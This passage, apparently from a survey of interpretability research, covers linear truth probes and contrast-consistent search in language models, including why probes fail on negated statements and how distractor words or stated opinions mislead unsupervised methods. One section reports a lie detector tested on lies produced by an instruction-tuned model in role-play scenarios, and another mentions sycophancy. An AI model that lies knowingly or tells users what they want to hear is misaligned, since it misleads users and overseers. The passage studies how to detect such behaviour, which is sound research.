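| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | *g* + *p* |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −*g* − *p* |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | −*g* + *p* |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | *g* − *p* |

The third column is identical to association, which is +1 for the two sentences about France and −1 for the two about Japan. This is because truth equals association times polarity. Multiplying both sides by polarity gives truth × polarity = association × polarity², and polarity² is always 1.

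For sentences like these, *p* is therefore an association direction, and a model can have one without representing the meaning of "not". Some later papers call *p* the "polarity direction", which is misleading because *p* does not encode whether a sentence contains "not". The model must also compute a coordinate along the general direction *g* before a linear probe can read truth in both affirmative and negated sentences.

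The word "universal" in the title refers partly to models. Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B.

### Why probes get negated statements backwards

The two-direction model predicts when a probe trained on affirmative statements will fail. Relative to their topic mean, true affirmative statements lie on average at *g* + *p* and false ones at −*g* − *p*. The difference in means is 2(*g* + *p*), so the probe points along *g* + *p*. Negated statements separate along *g* − *p*, because true ones lie on average at *g* − *p* and false ones at −*g* + *p*.

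How well the probe works on negated statements depends on the dot product of these two directions. It is positive if the probe gives true negated statements higher scores than false ones on average, and negative if it gives them lower scores. Writing |*g*| for the length of *g*,

(*g* + *p*) · (*g* − *p*) = |*g*|² − *g* · *p* + *p* · *g* − |*p*|² = |*g*|² − |*p*|².

The middle terms cancel regardless of the angle between *g* and *p*. The probe therefore ranks negated statements correctly on average if *g* is longer than *p*, and backwards if *p* is longer. If they are equally long, it performs at chance.

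In two example cases, *g* and *p* are perpendicular, so the corresponding figure for affirmative statements is |*g* + *p*|² = |*g*|² + |*p*|².

| Length of *g* | Length of *p* | Affirmative statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 16 − 9 = 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 + 16 = 25 | 9 − 16 = −7 |

The two probes separate affirmative statements equally well, so testing them on affirmative statements cannot show which one will fail on negated ones. Even the successful probe has a much smaller margin on negated statements, 7 instead of 25, so ordinary variation between sentences will cause more errors there.

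Real models can fall into the second case. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted a truth direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The cosine between the direction that separates true from false affirmative statements and the one that does so for negated statements was −0.415. A negative cosine means that *p* is longer than *g*, and if the two are perpendicular, a cosine of −0.415 makes *p* about one and a half times as long. The general direction had an AUROC of 0.954 on the same negated statements. The information was therefore available to a linear probe, but training on affirmative statements led the probe to the wrong direction. Poulis and colleagues found that whether *p* or *g* is longer also depends on the layer.

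The remedy is to train on both affirmative and negated statements. The sum of *g* + *p* and *g* − *p* is 2*g*, so *p* cancels. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark got better probes when they added negated statements about the same cities, even though the negations required no new facts.

The same arithmetic shows which contrast pairs suit CCS. Once normalisation has removed the average for each polarity, the difference between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is (*g* + *p*) − (−*g* + *p*) = 2*g*. For "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan", it is −2*g*. The association direction cancels in both pairs, leaving only the general one. If the two statements differ in the country instead, as in "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", the difference is 2(*g* + *p*), and for the negated versions in the same order, it is −2(*g* − *p*).

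Vicidomini ran this comparison with pairs whose halves have the same polarity but differ in a content word. He mixed affirmative and negated pairs and looked for the direction that accounts for most of the variation in the differences between halves. That direction had a cosine of 0.959 with *p* and 0.157 with *g*. The method recovered association instead of truth, even though it received no polarity labels and each pair contained exactly one true statement.

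### A classifier for statements and lies

Bürger and colleagues used the model to build a lie detector called TTPD, for "Training of Truth and Polarity Direction". It works as follows:

1. Estimate *g* from labelled affirmative and negated statements.
2. Find another direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, whether they are true or false.
3. Measure each activation along these two directions, and train a logistic regression on the two resulting numbers.

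The direction in step 2 lets the classifier use different cut-offs on *g* for affirmative and negated statements, though it carries no information about truth by itself. Separate cut-offs matter because "not" may shift all negated statements along *g*, so a single cut-off would label too many of them true or too many false. This direction is different from *p*, which the classifier leaves out because it would help with one polarity and cause errors with the other.

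TTPD was 94% accurate on factual statements about topics left out of training. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on lies generated by LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, defining a lie as a false statement that a model outputs knowingly. They used 52 scenarios from earlier work in which the model plays a role and has some reason to lie. Bürger sorted the replies by hand into lies and honest answers. According to the talk on *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified the replies with 93.8% accuracy (standard deviation 1.5 points). Ordinary logistic regression reached about 79% and CCS about 73%, and both varied much more between training runs.

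The result on lies is impressive because the training data were short sentences on topics such as cities and chemical symbols, but it is less settled than the result on factual statements. The abstract on the conference page for *Truth is Universal* reports that a classifier based on the general direction was 95% accurate on simple statements but 82% accurate on lies, so accuracy on lies differed considerably between versions of the work. The test was also small, with 52 scenarios and short replies. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations ending in a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

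### What the view needs to be true

This view requires the language model to represent truth along the same direction across sentence forms, but not to compute it compositionally. "Paris is not in Japan" lies on the true side of *g* whether the model worked out the negation or memorised the sentence. The difference matters for elicitation mainly when claims are combined in unfamiliar ways, because the model has no memorised answer for those combinations.

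A shared direction could also arise without any built-in logic. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that in ordinary text, true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Tracking whether the preceding text is true can therefore help a model predict what comes next. A small artificial model trained on data with this property developed a linear truth encoding. In real language models, false statements at the start of a text also bias later predictions, as expected if the hypothesis is right. A false statement is equally useful for predicting further falsehoods whether it is negated or affirmative, so training could favor encoding both in the same way.

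The view does depend on *g* staying the same on sentences unlike those used to find it, and the argument about negation shows how this could fail. Suppose a model has a third direction, *r*, which separates true from false statements one way in English and the opposite way in French. If the training set is entirely English, *r* always appears together with *g*, so the estimated general direction is *g* + *r*. French statements separate along *g* − *r*, and the probe gets them backwards if *r* is longer than *g*. Training on both affirmative and negated statements removes *p* from the estimate, but not *r* or any other direction that depends on a property that was constant in the training data.

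Evidence suggests that truth directions vary with the material, though they do not necessarily reverse. Vicidomini compared a single direction, fitted to affirmative pairs, with a full linear probe, which can combine information from several directions. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the single direction had an AUROC of 0.938 and the full probe 0.989. On a mixture of two datasets with many kinds of claims, the single direction fell to 0.638 and the full probe to 0.841. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly describes a range from general truth directions to domain-specific ones. Probes trained on factual statements failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy failed on factual statements. Training on all the domains together still produced a direction that worked across them. A general direction may therefore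 exist even when a probe trained on one domain misses it, but finding it requires labelled examples from enough different domains.

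## The view that a probe which breaks under negation has not found beliefs

On the two-direction model, probes fail on negated sentences because of their training data, and adding negated examples can fix the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann were more pessimistic in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), which appeared a year before *Truth is Universal*. They showed that two prominent kinds of probe failed on simple negations, and argued that such probes track properties that merely coincide with truth in the training sentences. Adding more negations to the training data would rule out only some of those properties.

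### Supervised probes on negated statements

Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks to label statements true or false from the activations of OPT-6.7b, a language model from Facebook. Their six datasets contained 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". To check whether each probe had learned something general, they trained it on five datasets and tested it on the sixth. Few of the statements contained a negation.

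Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They used activations from layers 52, 56 and 60, trained ten probes for each test set and layer, and kept the most accurate one. Accuracy on affirmative statements ranged from 69% for chemical elements to 97% for capitals.

They then negated some of the statements about scientific facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

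| Topic and layer | Affirmative statements | Negated statements, affirmative training only | Negated statements, some negated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| Facts, 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| Facts, 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies, 52 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| Companies, 56 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| Companies, 60 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

After training on affirmative statements alone, five of the six probes did worse than chance. For the last column, Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other topic to the training data. The probes tested on negated facts, for example, had already seen the labeled affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Accuracy was still between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned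 a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings.

The probes seem to have used a mixture of features, some of which reversed under negation. With the same cut-off, a probe that used only association and was 82% accurate on affirmative facts would be about 18% accurate on negated ones. These probes scored around 40%, so they did not use association alone. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain that score either, because labelling every negated statement "false" would give 50%.

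The results in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The 550 negated company statements made up only about 3% of the training data, so a probe could get many of them wrong and still fit the training data well. Marks and Tegmark, and later Bürger and colleagues, got better results by training on similar numbers of affirmative and negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann also looked only at the last few layers, whereas Poulis and colleagues found that probes transferred well in the middle layers of a different model. And if LLaMA 30b itself handled "not" poorly, the probe's errors would be partly due to the model.

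### CCS on statements and their negations

Most of the contrast pairs in the original CCS experiments differed in a final label. Levinstein and Herrmann instead paired each statement with its negation, which tests the logical idea behind the method more directly. CCS accuracy was between 50%, the lowest possible score, and 57%. The table shows their results for probes with one hidden layer of 100 units.

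| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

The losses are close to zero, so the probes met the CCS objective. The probes for layers 56 and 60 did so by detecting negation. They gave almost every affirmative statement a value near 1 and almost every negated one a value near 0, although only about half of each group was true. The probe for layer 52 found some other feature that met the objective but was unrelated to truth.

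Normalisation is meant to prevent a probe from detecting negation, and for linear probes it does. Once the affirmative and negated statements each have an average activation of zero, the average score *w* · *h* + *b* is *b* for both groups. A linear probe therefore cannot give every affirmative statement a positive score and every negated one a negative score, because the two averages would then differ. A probe with a hidden layer can still detect negation because it can use other differences between the groups, such as how the activations spread around their average.

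In a note to the 2024 journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge that their linear probes could not separate affirmative from negated statements after normalisation. The probes still found low-loss directions that were uncorrelated with truth. One likely reason is that a few hundred pairs do little to constrain a probe with thousands of weights. The two-direction model implies that pairs of this kind suit CCS, since association cancels within each pair. But this helps only if truth accounts for much of the remaining difference, and in the late layers of LLaMA 30b it apparently did not.

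### Why more negated sentences would not be enough

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that more negated training sentences would produce better probes. They have a deeper concern about properties that nobody can remove from the data. People can label only statements whose truth value they are sure of, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". Among the statements they can label, the true ones are also the ones that are widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would score well.

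To separate truth from common belief, an experimenter needs true statements that few people believe and false ones that many people believe. The more of these the training set contains, the harder it is to label correctly. Labeling mistakes tend to follow common belief, which makes it even harder to separate from truth. Azaria and Mitchell's set of scientific facts includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. A probe for common belief would match the label on this claim, much like the human simulator in the vault example.

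By comparison, negation is easy to test. Adding "not" to a statement with a known truth value gives another statement with a known truth value, so people can produce as many test examples as they like. If a probe fails even this test, there is little reason to trust it where no test is possible. A probe that passes may still be tracking what people commonly believe.

A supervised probe could also be accurate without reporting what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts stock prices accurately by reversing every tip from an uncle who is always wrong. The uncle does not believe these forecasts, since he buys shares according to his own predictions.

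### Whether a language model could have beliefs at all

Levinstein and Herrmann do not conclude that language models lack beliefs, and they reject two arguments for that view. Bender and colleagues (2021) called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together according to their statistics without reference to meaning. Shanahan (2022) argued that a basic language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences of words.

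According to Levinstein and Herrmann, both arguments confuse a system's goal with its means of achieving it. An investor who cares only about profit may still need accurate beliefs about companies. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could help a model predict the next word. But it may not, since accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some situations. They therefore consider the question of whether language models have beliefs largely empirical. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do in medical screening, the social deduction game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It concludes that "belief" is a useful abstraction for highly capable models in such settings.

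Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, raise a different objection, which applies even if a model represents the world. They argue that a belief, unlike something merely imagined, is defective if it is false. But the internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. If a simple but false picture of the world predicted the text best, a model that used it would be working as it should. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, but that further training for truthfulness can make truth a standard for its internal states.

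By this criterion, LLaMA 30b had no beliefs for the probes to miss, because it had received no such further training. Whether a model has beliefs matters less for elicitation than for the philosophy of mind, because a reliable internal record of whether the diamond is still in the vault would be useful whether or not it counted as a belief.

### Four standards for a belief representation

In their later work, Herrmann and Levinstein set out what an internal representation would have to be like to count as belief-like. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

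- **Accuracy:** what a probe reads from the representation is mostly correct on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** the values obey the laws of logic and probability, and the same measurement also works on logical combinations of sentences.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants.
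- **Use:** the model relies on the representation in deciding what to output.

The uncle example lacks use, which an experimenter can test by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a user who wants the cheaper of two record players, priced at $50 and $75. If an experimenter pushed the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards false, the model should recommend the $75 player as the cheaper one. This test is more demanding than checking whether the model outputs "TRUE" or "FALSE", as Marks and Tegmark did, because the altered belief has to affect a practical recommendation.

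Uniformity depends partly on the available methods. A direction that marks truth for one subject and falsehood for another would not be uniform, because reading it correctly requires knowing the subject. But uniformity does not require the same layer to work for every sentence. If a model evaluates "A and B" in a later layer than "A", a method that could predict the right layer for each sentence would still count as uniform.

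Herrmann and Levinstein give three reasons for requiring coherence across logical combinations. First, theories of rational belief assign a degree of belief to every combination of propositions, not just to simple ones. Second, a good measurement should give the same result when someone measures the same thing in two ways. Third, coherence lets us treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If a probe gave very different values to "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", it would be unclear what the model believes.

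They still consider coherence alone too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties can be coherent too. The main example in the 2023 paper was the property of being "true and commonly believed". The probability that a statement has this property and the probability that it lacks it always sum to one. But this example doesn't quite work against CCS, which applies the same probe to a statement and to its negation. If a statement is true but few people believe it, neither the statement nor its negation is "true and commonly believed". A probe for this property would give both a value near 0, and CCS would penalise it.

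Herrmann and Levinstein's later example, "true at world *w*", avoids this problem. Suppose *w* is a complete alternative history in which Napoleon won at Waterloo. In that history, every statement is either true or false, its negation has the opposite truth value, and "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. A probe for truth in *w* would therefore pass every logical test, including tests with much more complicated sentences than CCS uses. Logical tests can exclude candidates such as association, but they cannot distinguish the actual world from a consistent alternative. Checking the probe's accuracy helps here, because people know that Napoleon lost.

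### How much coherence belief requires

People are incoherent too, but we still say they have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that neither people nor models will be perfectly coherent, and require only enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful, which leaves open how much is enough.

Hofweber and colleagues separate having a degree of belief from having a rational one. They define a model's degree of belief in a proposition by how readily it assents when someone asks about it:

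degree of belief = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent)).

Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is it the case that Paris is in France?" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.2, and otherwise avoids the question. Its degree of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If it answers "yes" and "no" equally often when asked whether Paris is not in France, its degree of belief in the negation is 0.5. The two add up to 1.25 instead of 1. On this account the model still has both degrees of belief, but they are irrational, so failing under negation doesn't show that beliefs are absent. But the definition can't replace probes, because it relies on the model's answers, and Hofweber and colleagues note that it would not work for a model that can lie.

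Their argument for coherence also gives a way to measure how serious a violation is. The Brier score is the sum of the squared distances between degrees of belief and truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, so lower scores are better. A theorem by James Joyce implies that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, some coherent set scores better whatever the facts are. The table compares 0.75 and 0.5 with the nearest coherent pair.

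| Belief in the statement | Belief in its negation | Score if the statement is true | Score if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 | 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.1406 + 0.1406 = 0.2812 | 0.3906 + 0.3906 = 0.7812 |

The coherent pair scores better by about 0.031 in both cases. In general, if the two values add up to 1 + *e*, lowering each by *e*/2 improves the score by *e*²/2, so a small inconsistency worsens the score very little. If a probe assigned 0.95 to both statements, *e* would be 0.9 and its score would be 0.905 whatever the facts, about 0.4 worse than the 0.5 scored by a probe that assigned 0.5 to everything.

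This suggests that occasional contradictions differ from ignoring "not" altogether. If a person agreed with almost every familiar statement and also with its negation, we would suspect that they didn't understand "not", rather than that they held hundreds of contradictory beliefs. They might still know where Paris is. A probe's failure on negated sentences could therefore have at least three explanations: the model has no belief-like representation, the probe has found something else, or the model has beliefs but misreads the sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann did not check whether LLaMA 30b could correctly answer questions about the negated statements, so their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

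### From single sentences to inferences

A belief should also affect other beliefs. Someone who learns that four children are playing in water should become more confident that the children are wet. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether probes respond this way when a premise comes before the sentence they evaluate (the hypothesis).

Schouten and colleagues used two datasets. SNLI consists of pairs of sentences about pictures, such as the two about the children. EntailmentBank combines school science questions with facts that support the right answer. The prompts describe each premise and hypothesis as "correct" or "incorrect" instead of using the word "not", so the experiment tests whether the model registers that a premise has been rejected. They compared the probe's value for the hypothesis in five conditions, with no premise,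 an affirmed premise, a rejected premise, an unrelated premise, and random characters in place of the premise.

The premise effect is the value after an affirmed premise minus the value with no premise. An error occurs when a supporting premise lowers the value or a contradicting one raises it. Four further error scores measure other failures as multiples of the premise effect:

| Score | Expected behaviour |
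|---|---|
| E1 | Random characters do not change the value |
| E2 | An unrelated premise does not change the value |
| E3 | Rejecting a supporting premise does not raise the value, and rejecting a contradicting one does not lower it |
| E4 | Rejecting a premise has the same effect as affirming it |

E3 describes a model that treats what the text asserts as true, while E4 describes one that ignores those assertions and relies on its own assessment of the premise. If the value after a rejected premise lies between the other two, E3 and E4 add up to 1, so a probe cannot score zero on both.

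The table shows the average values for logistic regression probes on Llama-2-7B, which Schouten and colleagues had trained on text containing affirmed premises.

| Dataset | No premise | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise rejected | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| EntailmentBank | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

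Affirming a premise had a strong effect in the right direction, and these probes were 94% accurate on SNLI and 96% on EntailmentBank. But in SNLI, the value for a supported hypothesis rose from 0.51 to 0.81 even when the text called the premise incorrect, which is about three quarters of the effect of affirming it. The model has never seen the pictures in SNLI, so it had no independent reason to believe the premise, whereas it might reasonably ignore the rejection of a science fact that it knows to be true. The probes seem to have responded mainly to what the premise was about, much as an association probe ignores "not".

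Irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. For logistic regression probes trained on EntailmentBank without premises, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, which means that random characters and unrelated sentences changed the output about as much as a relevant premise did. Including premises in training reduced the scores to 0.52 and 0.58. Interpreting a shift in such a probe's output as a change of belief would often be wrong.

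Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changed the pattern of errors. Schouten and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-7B and found that the instruction-tuned one was much more sensitive, in its later layers, to whether the text affirmed or rejected a premise. They suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when those assertions conflict with its own evaluation. This would be a problem for elicitation, because a probe could then detect claims made in the conversation instead of what the model would otherwise represent as true.

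One experiment gives more support to the idea that models represent truth systematically. Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B along a direction towards false, then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable and those they contradicted became more probable, as logic requires. What the model represents about one sentence therefore affects what it represents about another. But the largest change was only about ten percentage points, so most of the inference probably doesn't depend on this direction.

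### Truth directions in context

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time, partly because methods for measuring this stability were undeveloped. Later studies have begun to measure it. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on material that included fact-checks, film synopses and legal texts. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before the false completion from the activation before the true one, and called the result a truth vector.

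In early layers, the truth vectors with and without context were almost perpendicular. Their directions were closest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models, but never matched. Context also tended to make the vectors longer. In Llama's final layer, they were 1.01 to 1.34 times as long with context as without it across eight datasets, while the other models gave mixed results, from 0.85 to 1.26. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training had the largest effect on direction. In Llama, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random text did.

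These measures are less informative about truth than the name "truth vector" suggests. For a true statement, the vector points from the refuting completion to the supporting one, and for a false statement it points the other way. Swapping the true and false labels would reverse the vectors both with and without context, so the angle between them and the ratio of their sizes would not change. The results therefore show how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, regardless of which is correct.

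*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that context can reverse a truth direction. The experimenters replayed scripted conversations, including one about consciousness, to a Gemma model and measured a direction that separated factual from non-factual answers. The direction remained fairly stable for general questions but inverted for questions about the conversation's subject, so that factual answers appeared non-factual and vice versa. This failure resembles the one under negation, except that the sentence being judged can stay the same while the text before it changes.

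### Measuring the stability of a belief

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measure how well a belief survives alongside a model's other beliefs. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also consider "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris.

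Their probe assigns each statement probabilities of being true, false or neither, where "neither" covers statements about invented places and words. A statement counts as a belief if "true" is the most probable of the three, and the threshold *t* is the lowest probability of "true" among all the beliefs. To measure how a belief P fares given another statement *x*, they apply a probe to the sentence "Given *x*, P". The stability of P is then

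stability(P) = the share of statements *x* that the model does not disbelieve for which P(P given *x*) > *t*.

Suppose a model does not disbelieve 200 other statements. If P's probability stays above the threshold given each of 150 of them, P's stability is 0.75. Across 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.71 for the medical uses of drugs and 0.74 for word definitions. A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

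Dies and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities for P, *x* and "Given *x*, P" were coherent. No more than 0.21% of the pairs met the requirements exactly, but most came close. Making the probabilities coherent typically meant adjusting each one by 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for drugs and 6.2 for definitions. This supports treating coherence as a matter of degree. Some of the coherence may come from the probe, however, because they trained it on conditional sentences labelled according to the same logic.

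They tested whether stability predicts behaviour by comparing beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and having a simulated user challenge the model's answer three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence in its answer changed more for the less stable beliefs. Most of these differences were small and uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one.

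It is also unclear how far low stability reflects conflicting beliefs. Most pairs of statements about cities concern different cities, so one should have no bearing on the other. If an irrelevant *x* pushes "Given *x*, P" below the threshold, the model may have no conflicting beliefs. The extra words may have disturbed the probe, as unrelated premises did in the experiments by Schouten and colleagues.

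## The view that consistency is too weak to single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that CCS could not reliably find what a language model knows even if the model handled "not" perfectly and no probe ever failed on a negated sentence. They prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy both of CCS's losses, and they show that CCS and similar methods sometimes sort questions by an irrelevant word or by someone's stated opinion instead of by the right answer.

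### Why any yes-or-no feature will do

Take any feature that each question either has or lacks, and let *h* be 1 for questions that have it and 0 for the others. Now define a probe that outputs *h* on one half of each contrast pair and the complement on the other half:

p(Yes) = *h* and p(No) = 1 − *h*.

The consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = [*h* − *h*]² = 0. The confidence loss is also 0, because either *h* or 1 − *h* is always 0. The averaged answer is ½ (*h* + 1 − (1 − *h*)) = *h*. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is whether the question has the feature.

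For example, suppose an experimenter asks whether film reviews are positive or negative, and adds "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Let *h* be 1 if the prompt ends in "Banana".

| Review | Last word | p(positive) | p(negative) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive (right) |
| Unfavourable | Banana | 1 | 0 | 0 | Positive (wrong) |
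| Favourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative (wrong) |
| Unfavourable | Shed | 0 | 1 | 0 | Negative (right) |

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs are less extreme. If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.2 to the two halves of a pair, replacing each value with its complement gives 0.1 and 0.8. The consistency loss is 0.01 in both cases, but the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". Doing this for selected questions can turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers at the same total loss. The theorem requires a small correction to the original confidence loss, which rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1.

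The theorems show that the losses cannot distinguish knowledge from other features, but they do not show that training will find those other features. A linear probe can behave like the one in the table only if the model's activations contain a suitable direction. That direction has to represent a combination of the label and the last word, with a high value for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and a low value otherwise. A direction that marks only "Banana" would not work, because both halves of a pair end in the same word and would get the same value. Whether models represent such odd combinations is an empirical question.

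### Distracting words, opinions and instructions

Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla-70B, a Google DeepMind model, and two 11-billion-parameter versions of T5, one of them instruction-tuned. They compared CCS with two methods that have no consistency loss: principal component analysis of the differences between the halves of each pair, and k-means, which sorts those differences into two clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starting points.

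When film reviews ended with an added "Banana" or "Shed", principal component analysis, k-means and CCS all fell to 50% accuracy on sentiment in Chinchilla. The first two methods and many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews by their last word, with 100% accuracy. A supervised probe still classified sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. The added words had less effect when the task was to identify a text's topic, which principal component analysis and k-means usually got right. They also had less effect on the instruction-tuned T5 than on the other models.

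A more realistic prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her opinion of whether the review was positive or negative, which was chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the review's sentiment poorly. One statement of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, while the experiments on the instruction-tuned T5 used five. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may have detected only whether the word in her opinion matched the label at the end of the prompt, so this result does not prove that the models represented Alice's beliefs.

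They therefore also tried an opinion that the prompt only implied. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice identifies topics correctly but refuses to classify any text as being about a company, because she is an anti-capitalist. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies but were accurate on other topics. The other two methods mostly gave the right answer. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues could not reproduce this result in three other models (*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, 2024), so it may not be robust.

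Even ordinary changes of wording affected the methods. Farquhar and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and added an instruction to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. This raised accuracy in Chinchilla, especially for principal component analysis and k-means. Laurito and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B with statements from the CommonClaim dataset. The instruction raised the accuracy of principal component analysis from 66% to 79% and that of CCS from 66% to 73%, or to 76% when the prompt attributed the instruction to a Professor Smith. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three prompts. The information was therefore equally available each time, but the accuracy of the unsupervised methods depended on the wording of the prompt, and there is no principled way to choose that wording.

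CCS and principal component analysis also agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. On unmodified prompts, principal component analysis and k-means did at least as well as CCS across Chinchilla's layers. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that contrast pairs and ordinary clustering explain much of the performance credited to the consistency loss. Scott Emmons had already suggested this based on the original results of Burns and colleagues. On this account, all these methods find whatever differs most between the halves of a pair, so they find truth only when nothing else differs more.

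### Exclusive-or features

Samuel Marks, co-author of *The Geometry of Truth*, doubted that the result with random words was possible, because it requires a model to combine two unrelated features into their exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of them is present. Rohin Shah, one of Farquhar's co-authors, suggested that a model with a direction for each of two features will often have another direction for their exclusive-or. Marks ran experiments to refute this but ended up confirming it, as he reported in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024).

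The experiments used statements about cities and their negations. Marks put "Alice:" before half of them and "Bob:" before the rest, then trained linear probes on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether a sentence contained exactly one of "Alice" and "not", although the model has no obvious use for this information. Training seems to have produced this feature, because the probe did no better than 75% when Marks shuffled the model's weights. A probe can reach 75% without the feature by detecting whether at least one of the two words is present, which gives the wrong answer only when both are.

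This matters for CCS because truth has the same form as the distracting feature in a contrast pair. Whether "positive" is the true label depends on whether it matches the review, and the distracting feature depends on whether the label matches the last word. If models combine the label with many features of a question, each of those features gives CCS another candidate. If they also represented combinations of combinations, *n* features would have 2ⁿ − 1 exclusive-ors, counting the features themselves, which is seven for three features and over a million for 20. Burns's plan to pick out the model's knowledge from a handful of truth-like features would then be unworkable.

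Supervised probes would also generalize poorly. The exclusive-or of truth and "about geography" reverses its relation to truth when the subject changes, much like the direction that reversed between English and French. A probe trained only on sentences about geography would partly learn this exclusive-or, and if the model represented it as strongly as truth, the probe's accuracy would fall to chance on other subjects. But supervised probes often transfer to new subjects, and Marks found that a truth probe trained on "Alice:" statements worked on "Bob:" statements.

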